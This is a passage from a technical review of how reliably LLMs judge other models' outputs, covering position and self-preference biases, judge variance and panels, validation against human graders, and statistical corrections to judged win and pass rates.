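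Claude 3 Opus with the entire book did best and clearly beat retrieval, but its F1 score for detecting unfaithful claims was only 58.2 out of 100. If precision and recall were equal, it would have found about 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 29 faithful ones. Readers' quotations worked less well than retrieved passages, which suggests the models also needed the surrounding context. Newer models may do much better with whole books, but the more recent studies described here used much shorter texts.

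Kim and colleagues also found that about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute, and only 37% directly contradicted the text. In one summary, a mother confronts another character over a stolen manuscript. This never happens in the book, but no single passage disproves it, and a search is likely to return other scenes with the same two people. Another summary described a mostly linear novel as non-linear, which a judge can't refute without following the order of events through the book. One reader said the right citation for a claim about style or intent would be the whole book.

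Retrieval is much cheaper, however. The summaries in *FABLES* contain about 24 claims each. Checking every claim separately against a 121,000-token book takes about 2.9 million input tokens per summary, which costs $0.87 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $14.50 with Claude Opus 4.8 at the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give. Using five retrieved passages per claim takes about 31,000 tokens per summary, or roughly 1% as many. A sensible compromise is to use retrieval for specific claims, such as a date or the outcome of a vote, and to check claims about the plot, motives and themes against the whole book.

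Neither check detects omissions, since a summary consisting of one true sentence would get a perfect score. A judge can find omissions if it is given the reference in a separate call and asked only to look for missing points. The call that checks for false statements should include the document but not the reference, because the FRANK results suggest that a judge with both may reject true sentences because the reference leaves them out.

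## Order, authorship and other biases of LLM judges

A judge that has the right evidence in its prompt can still favour an output for reasons unrelated to quality. It may prefer an output because of its position in the prompt, or because a related model wrote it. It may also give a different verdict when it receives the same prompt again.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an output because of where it appears. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of outputs in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different output each time, so its verdict has reversed.

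One measure of position bias is how far the share of wins for answers shown first is from 50%. By this measure, Norman and colleagues found almost no bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.2 percentage points) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.4), some in Claude Haiku 4.5 (4.1) and GPT-4o (4.5), and a lot in Qwen 3 8B (19.2). But a judge that favors whichever answer comes first on some questions, and whichever comes second on equally many others, would also score zero.

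The reversal rate doesn't have this problem, and it is often much higher. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

The bias also varies with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in 908 comparisons. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. Norman and colleagues' figure for the same model does not indicate such a strong bias.

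Some reversals are due to chance. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how to tell when chance can't be the whole explanation. If a judge picks the output it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, then

reversal rate = 2p(1 − p),

which is never above 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first place with probability q, then

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)²,

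which is never below 50%. Their Gemma 2 judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which is what a judge that ignored the content and picked the first place 88% of the time would do. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) were below 50%, so their rates could reflect chance, a milder position bias or both.

When a judge also says how much better one output is, a simple calculation separates its preference for an output from its preference for a place. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts to a scale from +2 (the first output is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Then

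preference for the output = (verdict − verdict after the swap) / 2

preference for the first place = (verdict + verdict after the swap) / 2

If a judge gives +2 and then +1 after the swap, both in favor of the output shown first, its preference for the output that was originally first is 0.5 and its preference for the first position is 1.5. This assumes that the steps on the scale are equal.

### Why a reversal is different from a tie

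Many researchers count a reversal as a tie. An and colleagues' method of counting both verdicts has the same effect, and either approach pulls win rates towards 50%. If the judge reverses its verdict on a share r of the questions, and the model's win rate on the rest is w, then

reported win rate = 50% + (1 − r) × (w − 50%).

A model that wins 70% of the consistent verdicts scores 68% overall if the judge reverses its verdict 10% of the time when the answers are swapped, but only 54% if it does so 80% of the time. The 54% alone doesn't show whether the two models are nearly equal or the judge mostly chose by position.

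If the reversal rate is the same for every model, the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink and are harder to distinguish from chance. If the rate differs between models, the ranking can change. A model with a 60% win rate on consistent verdicts and 10% reversals scores 59% overall, while one with a 70% win rate and 70% reversals scores 56%.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) suggests that judges often reverse their verdicts on outputs they don't rate as equally good, so counting reversals as ties may be misleading. In a test on the relevance of text passages, judges were more than 95% confident in both of their contradictory verdicts on about 75% of the tied pairs.

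These artificial ties can be common. *WARP* (2026), a paper on population opinions, reports a 46% tie rate for Claude Sonnet 4 under a procedure that converts inconsistent verdicts to ties. Papers should therefore report reversals separately from ties the judge declared. Dropping the reversed questions isn't a safe alternative, because the outputs probably differ most on the questions that remain.

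### LongJudgeBench: judges on very long outputs

Most tests of judges use outputs of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, published in June 2026, introduced LongJudgeBench, whose outputs average 9,250 tokens. It combines six datasets with expert judgements. In five of them the judge chooses the better of two outputs, and in the sixth, VerifyBench, it decides whether an answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of the judge's decisions that match the experts'.

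| Dataset | Average output, in tokens | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench: research reports in Chinese, plain text | 18,013 | 0.65 |
| RealDeepResearch: research reports in Chinese and English, with formatting | 10,131 | 0.45 |
| SurGE: surveys of scientific literature | 28,758 | 0.56 for structure, 0.54 for content |
| WritingPreferenceBench: creative writing | 3,509 | 0.58 |
| VerifyBench: long chains of reasoning | 3,053 | 0.67 |
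| MA: medical reviews | 4,764 | 0.50 |

LongJudgeBench tests judges on long outputs rather than long inputs. Its typical output is much longer than even a 900-word summary of a novel. The benchmark therefore measures how well judges assess a long report, but provides little evidence of whether they can check a short summary against a whole book.

The researchers tested eight judges, including GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.6, with and without reference material and a rubric. Mean accuracy over all 32 combinations was 0.56, compared with about 0.5 for choosing randomly between two outputs. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, reached 0.67. The errors include cases where the prompt was too long for the judge or the judge refused to answer.

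References raised average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, but most of this gain came from VerifyBench, where the judge can compare a final answer with the correct one and accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.82. Without VerifyBench and creative writing (which had no references), the average rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. References therefore helped far more with checking answers than with judging the quality of long texts.

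A long output can mislead a judge. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about the program's syntax and other general topics, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. If a judge inflates scores more for broad, well-organised answers than for others, it favours the models that write them.

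The researchers also swapped the order of the outputs in the two datasets that use pairwise judging. The table shows how often each judge gave contradictory verdicts when it had no reference or rubric.

| Judge | Reversals, creative writing | Reversals, medical reviews | Accuracy, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% | 0.62 |
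| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 0.51 |

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Kimi-K2.6 rarely reversed its verdicts on creative writing, yet it was slightly less accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reversed most of its verdicts. Each reversed pair contributes one right and one wrong verdict, so if there were no ties or failed calls, DeepSeek must have been right on about 72% of the pairs it judged consistently, and Kimi on only 57%. DeepSeek's consistent verdicts may have covered easier pairs, but a low reversal rate can't replace a comparison with human judgements.

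### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs that it or a closely related model wrote. It is easy to confuse with quality, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they deserve it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" score, which stands in for the output's actual quality, from the judge's score for its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior output than a similarly inferior one from another model. This avoids mistaking a general failure to notice errors for self-preference.

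Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts and four families of open models to compare how judges from different families rated the same family's answers. In the next table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting ties and reversals as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
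|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

Differences are calculated from unrounded figures. A simpler method would compare each judge's support for its own model family with its support for the other families. This would give Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi about zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

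The average difference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on many leaderboards. In the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. The true preference may be larger than 6.7 points, because a reversed verdict counts as half and so hides any preference on that question. The difference was 21.1 points on consistent verdicts alone, but these cover a selected set of questions and come more from some judges than others. All four families are several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

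Familiarity may explain part of the effect. The judges gave tokens in text from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The drop doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since better text may also be easier to predict.

### Leaving out a judge's verdicts on itself

One remedy is to use several judges and drop each judge's verdicts on its own outputs. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The models summarised texts from five collections, one of which contains long Chinese web novels. All five models then scored the models' summaries and a human-written one from 1 to 5. Each judge was given the source and all six summaries in random order, without the writers' names.

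The table shows the human summaries' average lead over the models' summaries, with and without the judges' ratings of their own summaries. Each judge contributes a fifth of the full average, so five times the difference between the two averages is how much more favourably the models rated themselves than the other four judges did.

| Criterion | Human lead, own verdicts left out | Human lead, own verdicts included | Extra credit models gave themselves |
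|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Faithfulness | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Coherence | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Conciseness | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.37 |

Liu and colleagues stress that including the judges' verdicts on their own summaries reversed only three of the 20 comparisons between human and model summaries, all on coherence or conciseness. But the models favored their own summaries most on faithfulness, where the human summaries led by too much for this to change the result. Differences between two strong models are often much smaller, so self-preference could easily decide which one ranks higher.

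Leaving out judges' scores for their own summaries creates a smaller problem, because each model then has a different panel. Suppose four judges give every summary a 4 and the fifth gives every summary a 3. The fifth judge's own summaries average 4, while the other models' summaries average 3.75. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores before combining them would fix this. Neither step removes a preference for related models or for a style that all the judges share.

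### Preference for machine-written text

LLM judges may also favour machine-written text in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this preference varies with word overlap. They used 562 articles from news sites and WikiSum, a collection of how-to texts, each with a human summary of about 100 words. Nine small models read each article with a human summary and a machine summary, and chose the better summary. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge made it with the summaries in both orders.

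The overlap measure was the average of two ROUGE scores and two BLEU scores. Because ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55, the researchers also had models rephrase human summaries while keeping many of their long phrases.

The judges rarely chose the human summary, however much it overlapped with the machine summary. All but the smallest Gemma 3 model chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell, even when a model with one billion parameters had written it. When the two were very similar, the judges more often chose based on the order in which the summaries appeared.

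The LLM judges were most likely to prefer the summaries that ROUGE scores lowest. Part of this preference may be for the style in which language models write, although the usual explanation for such a conflict is that the judge has recognised a good paraphrase.

The study can't show how much of the preference is bias, because no person judged which summary was better. Its main pattern, that the preference weakens as overlap rises, also has a simpler explanation. A judge with any consistent preference for one kind of text should show it less as the two texts become more alike. The results may not apply to the judges that benchmarks usually use, since most of the models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and 100-word summaries are weak evidence about long ones.

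Liu and colleagues used larger judges than Fang and colleagues, and these judges preferred the human summaries. Human summaries won 70–95% of comparisons with each model according to the judges, and 66–90% according to people. Liu and colleagues' judges also scored four separate criteria, while Fang and colleagues' judges only had to name the best summary.

Most benchmarks compare models with each other, so a judge's bias towards machine-written text changes the ranking only if the judge favours some models' styles over others. To check for this, researchers can have another model rewrite a sample of each model's outputs in the same style, confirm that the facts are unchanged, and see whether the judge still ranks the models in the same order.

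### Different verdicts on the same prompt

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three judges three times on identical prompts. In SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In MT-Bench, they compared two chatbot conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two sets of ratings. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

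| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run | SummaC accuracy, majority of three | SummaC accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Taking the majority verdict raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling, the random choice of words, makes judges less accurate. But the evidence is weak, because the drop was at most 0.7 points, which is similar to or smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

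Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and researchers usually set it to zero to reduce randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains because cloud services process many requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations.

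In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how this remaining variation affects rankings of ten models. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs on two benchmarks. On questions where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. But the same models made up its top three and top five in all ten runs, because scattered changes mostly average out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 produced less stable rankings, with a different top three or top five in about half of the pairs of runs.

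Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari checked 15 expectations that one particular model would beat another. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. The limited number of questions also added more uncertainty to the overall ranking than variation between runs did. Someone with money for more judge calls will therefore usually gain more from new questions or a second judge than from a tenth run.

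Repeating a judgement doesn't reduce bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on repetition in one of Ayyagari's tests, but *BayesJudge* found that it strongly favoured whichever news summary came second. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, likewise concluded that repetition gives a more precise estimate of a biased score.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from different families should help if their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven families. They had to decide how two short statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each item. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

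effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

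The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items in the main dataset, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On the two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. These comparisons understate the panel's practical value because researchers often don't know in advance which judge will be best. The average judge in the main dataset was right on only 67.5% of the items, clearly fewer than the panel.

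These were short classification tasks, but Kohli found the same shortage of independent votes on a pairwise preference test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training seed still shared some errors. Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation therefore makes a small difference between models look more certain than it is.

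A panel's results also depend on which judges are in it. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge came from the same family as one of the compared models, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel with one judge from each family. It is safer to choose judges from families with no model in the comparison, and to show how the ranking changes when each judge is left out.

Choosing judges to suit the task can help more than adding more judges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, compared ten judges' scores with human scores for summaries and for answers based on retrieved text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary was supported by its source, but one of the worst at judging whether it was complete. When the judges scored whether retrieved text supported an answer, the average of all ten had a Kendall's tau of 0.58 with human scores,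 while the best single judge had 0.63. A system that predicted which judges would be reliable for each answer, and gave them more weight, reached 0.68. But it did worse on longer answers, and it needed human scores for the same kind of task as training data.

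## Checking a judge against people before trusting its ranking

LLM judges' biases vary so much from task to task that even a judge with good results on a published benchmark has to be checked on the answers a researcher wants to rank. The first step is to have people grade a sample of those answers.

### Drawing the sample

The sample needs answers from every model in the comparison, because a judge can be fairly reliable on one model's answers and nearly useless on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J:

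J = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 when it judged Gemma 3 12B's. The link between the two Gemma models can't fully explain this gap, since Mistral Large had a similar one (0.38 and 0.09). Anyone who tested these judges only on Qwen's answers would greatly overestimate how well they judge Gemma 3 12B's.

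The sample should also cover every input length. A model that received only the start of a book leaves out the ending, while one that received all of it may confuse two characters, and a judge may catch one of these mistakes more often than the other.

Suppose a test covers six models at three input lengths. Ten documents per length, with one question each, give 30 questions and 180 answers to grade. If all the models answer the same questions, each grader reads each document only once, but ten documents of 128,000 tokens still take nearly 70 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Asking several questions about fewer documents takes less reading but gives less independent information. Researchers should pick the questions at random within each length and hide the models' names and the judge's verdicts from the graders.

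### Agreement between people

Several people should grade the same answers, because a judge's agreement with people means little until it is compared with how often they agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of comparisons from MT-Bench, a rate that would look poor if two experts hadn't agreed with each other on only 66%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a majority verdict is usually easier to match than one person's.

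If human graders often disagree, the instructions may be unclear, the graders may lack the necessary knowledge, or the question may be a matter of taste. Researchers should find out which before they test the judge. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a judge only if agreement among people is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. In its simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1.

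### HELMET's check of single claims

For HELMET, Yen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o judges single claims as people do. They took ten summaries by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B from each of their two datasets. They decided whether each summary supported each of five key points, giving 50 verdicts per dataset, and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. They say only that they ran a similar check on precision, where the judge decides whether the reference supports the summary's sentences.

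| Cohen's kappa, GPT-4o and people | Novels | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.83 |

They also agreed with every fluency verdict they sampled.

If summaries supported about half the key points, a kappa of 0.76 means agreement on 44 of 50 verdicts. With so few verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.94, so the difference in recall between novels and lawsuits could easily be due to chance. The interval would be wider if errors tend to cluster within summaries.

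High agreement on claims doesn't show that the final score measures a summary's overall quality. Kappa would be just as high if the key points left out what a reader most wants to know, or if the F1 formula gave precision too much weight. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 59 models, so it can't show whether GPT-4o is more lenient with some models than with others.

People did not rank the models either. Yen and colleagues considered that too expensive and relied on an established pattern, that larger models in a family handle long inputs better than smaller ones. Their score follows this pattern, which is reassuring, but they chose the score partly for that reason, so it is poor evidence about a model that might break the pattern. A direct test would be to show people two summaries of the same book and count how often they prefer the one with the higher score.

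### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues offer a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can take the place of a human grader:

1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge grades them too.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they measure how closely the judge matches the remaining people and how closely the omitted person does. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For numerical grades, it is the root mean squared difference.
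3. They calculate the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the omitted person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the judge. An item on which they are equal counts towards both.
4. A paired t-test shows whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a tolerance, ε.
5. The researchers repeat this for every person and adjust the results for the number of tests.
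6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people. With three people, it has to win against two.

The tolerance exists because human grades cost more than a judge's, so a slightly worse judge can still be worth using. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the judge is compared with experts, 0.15 with other skilled graders and 0.1 with crowd workers.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge's share is 0.78 and the omitted person's is 0.82. The judge and the person are then equal on 60 items, the judge is better on 18, and the person is better on 22. The difference between the shares is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.063. This difference is about 2.5 standard errors below a tolerance of 0.2, so the judge wins at that tolerance, but it is less than one standard error below a tolerance of 0.1, where the judge doesn't win. Because the choice of tolerance can change the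 result, researchers should make it before they see the data.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings. None passed when the prompt contained only instructions. With four graded examples added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average over repeated samples of 100 items. Results also differed by criterion, with most models passing on coherence and relevance but failing on fluency and consistency (whether the article supports the summary). A judge that passes on overall quality may therefore still judge accuracy poorly.

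The test's underlying measure can favor a poor judge when most grades are the same. On SummEval, Mistral-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with people's, against 0.54 for GPT-4o's. Yet Mistral matched the remaining people at least as well as the omitted person did on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of grades. A judge that nearly always gives the most common grade will be close to people on most items without telling good summaries from bad ones. Reporting the correlation alongside the test result helps readers spot such a judge.

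### When different people grade different items

The test requires the same people to grade every item, which is hard to arrange when an item is a book. Omar and colleagues developed an extension, AltRA-Test, that works when each item has at least three human grades, whoever gave them. It repeats the following procedure many times (300 in their experiments):

1. Draw as many items as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
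2. Draw three human grades for each item and calculate their agreement, R(people). Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three grades with the judge's and calculate the agreement again, R(mixed).
4. Calculate the adjusted difference:

adjusted difference = R(mixed) − R(people) + 0.1 × (1 − R(people))

The judge passes if the adjusted difference is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

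The last term is the tolerance, which lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth. People's agreement on SummEval is 0.60, so their disagreement is 0.40 and the tolerance is 0.04. The mixed agreement may therefore fall to 0.56 before any allowance for chance. It rose to 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but fell to 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra, which was outside the tolerance.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Judges that passed with 300 real items needed a median of 111. About 100 items are therefore often enough, though a judge that fails with 100 might pass with more.

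Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a judge tested with several prompts has more chances to pass by luck. Researchers who try several prompts should choose one using some of the graded items and run the test on the rest.

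Neither test can detect a bias that people and the judge share. Both tests also pool all the items, so a judge could pass them while consistently overrating one model.

### Rankings and single answers

To check for that, researchers can take each model's average grade from the judge and subtract its average grade from people. If the difference is larger for one model than for the others, the judge may rank that model too high.

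They should also compare single answers, because a judge can rank models perfectly while grading individual answers badly. In this example, people and a judge grade three models' answers to four questions from 1 to 5:

| Question | A, people | A, judge | B, people | B, judge | C, people | C, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
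| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The judge and the people give each model the same average grade, so Kendall's tau is 1. But the judge is two points off on half of the answers. The correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.4 over all 12 answers. Within any one model it is zero, so the judge's grades rank the models correctly but don't separate a model's good answers from its bad ones.

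Such a judge is adequate for ranking these three models, but it would be useless for finding a model's failures or choosing its best answers. We also have less reason to trust it on a new model, because its scoring errors there may not cancel out. Item-level agreement also rests on far more data, since a sample with six models and 180 answers gives only six points for a system-level comparison.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges and measured their agreement with people on individual summaries, using SummEval's 1,600 summaries. The correlation between the judges' and people's estimates of a summary's quality was 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when they included only the experts and the judges with at least seven billion parameters.

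They also counted a summary as hard to rate on a criterion when its ratings strayed far, on average, from what the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion would predict. Judges and people barely agreed on which cases were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.09, and agreement between the larger judges and the experts was no better. Disagreement among judges therefore poorly predicts which answers people will find difficult, and having people check only the cases where judges disagree could miss many errors. The judges' ratings were least predictable on consistency, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for people.

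### Sampling error and the bootstrap

Even a judge that always agrees with people can produce the wrong ranking if the test has too few questions. If each question produces a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n questions is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a win rate is largest when the rate is 50%. With the 96 questions that An and colleagues used, it is at most 0.5 / √96 = 0.051, or about five percentage points. GPT-4-32k's win rate against the baseline was 54.2%, with a 95% interval (about two standard errors on either side) of 44% to 64%. This isn't enough to conclude that GPT-4-32k was better than the baseline. Ties reduce the standard error to about four points, but the interval still includes 50%.

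The questions come from only 17 documents, which adds uncertainty. If results for questions on the same document had a correlation of just 0.1, the five points would become about six. Distinguishing a measured rate of 54% from 50% takes around 600 independent questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 54%, a test needs about 1,200.

The paired bootstrap estimates uncertainty when two models answer the same questions:

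1. List each question with both models' scores.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and keep the two scores for each question together. From five questions, one draw might be 2, 2, 5, 1, 4.
3. Subtract one model's average from the other's.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't established which model is better. Fiedler recommends resampling the units that the test's design treats as independent. When each document has several questions, that means resampling whole documents and keeping all their questions.

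Pairing the two models' scores by question matters because a hard question usually lowers both. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.8. Over 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points with pairing, compared with 4.2 if the models had answered different questions. A five-point lead is convincing with a standard error of 1.9 but could easily be due to chance with one of 4.2. This calculation requires each model's score on each question, so readers can't repeat it if a paper publishes only averages.

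Researchers can also rank all the models in every bootstrap draw and report how often each pair swaps order. This shows the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of models. With seven models, each pair in the wrong order lowers tau by 2/21, or about 0.1. For two unrelated rankings of seven models, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

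If a judge marks answers as right or wrong, researchers can use its error rates on the human-graded sample to correct the pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected rate is (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where the denominator is Youden's J. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 66% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. With 60 correct answers in every 100, the judge would accept 54 of the correct ones (90%) and 12 of the 40 wrong ones (30%), which gives the observed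 66.

If the error rates are the same for every model, the correction changes the gaps between models but never their order. It can change the ranking only when the rates differ, and then using one set of rates for all the models can make matters worse:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 60% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Judged pass rate | 66% | 73% |
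| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 71% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60% | 57% |

Model A is better, but the judge accepts more of B's wrong answers and puts B seven points ahead. Applying A's error rates to both models widens B's false lead to 11 points. Fiedler found a real case in the MMLU-Pro biology questions, where a correction that used shared error rates favoured the weaker model with high confidence. He advises researchers to report J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. Models should share error rates only if the interval for the difference includes zero, but this isn't enough to justify sharing them, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

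The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the 66% comes from 100 answers, and the error rates come from 50 correct and 50 wrong answers that people graded. The standard error of the corrected rate is about ten points, compared with five for the uncorrected one. If people had graded 100 of the model's answers themselves, the standard error would also have been about five points, without the judge's bias.

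If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than direct grading with the same human effort. The judge must also grade a very large number of answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough. The correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of all six models they examined, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

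Another estimate, PPI++, starts from people's grades and uses the judge to reduce the noise:

estimate = people's average on graded answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on graded answers)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's grades follow people's more closely. If people accept 58% of the graded answers, the judge accepts 64% of the same answers and 66% of all answers, and λ is 0.5, then the estimate is 58 + 0.5 × (66 − 64) = 59%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable even when J was low. It requires human grades for each model, and the graded answers must be a fair sample of all that model's answers. The first formula still works if the share of correct answers differs between the graded sample and the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

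### Answers that should lose

Before paying for human grades, researchers can test whether a judge detects obvious flaws. They take about 50 good answers, make a worse copy of each, and have the judge either compare the two in both orders or grade each one separately.

| Worse copy | How to make it | Possible weakness if the judge doesn't prefer the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Put the sentences in random order | Ignores coherence |
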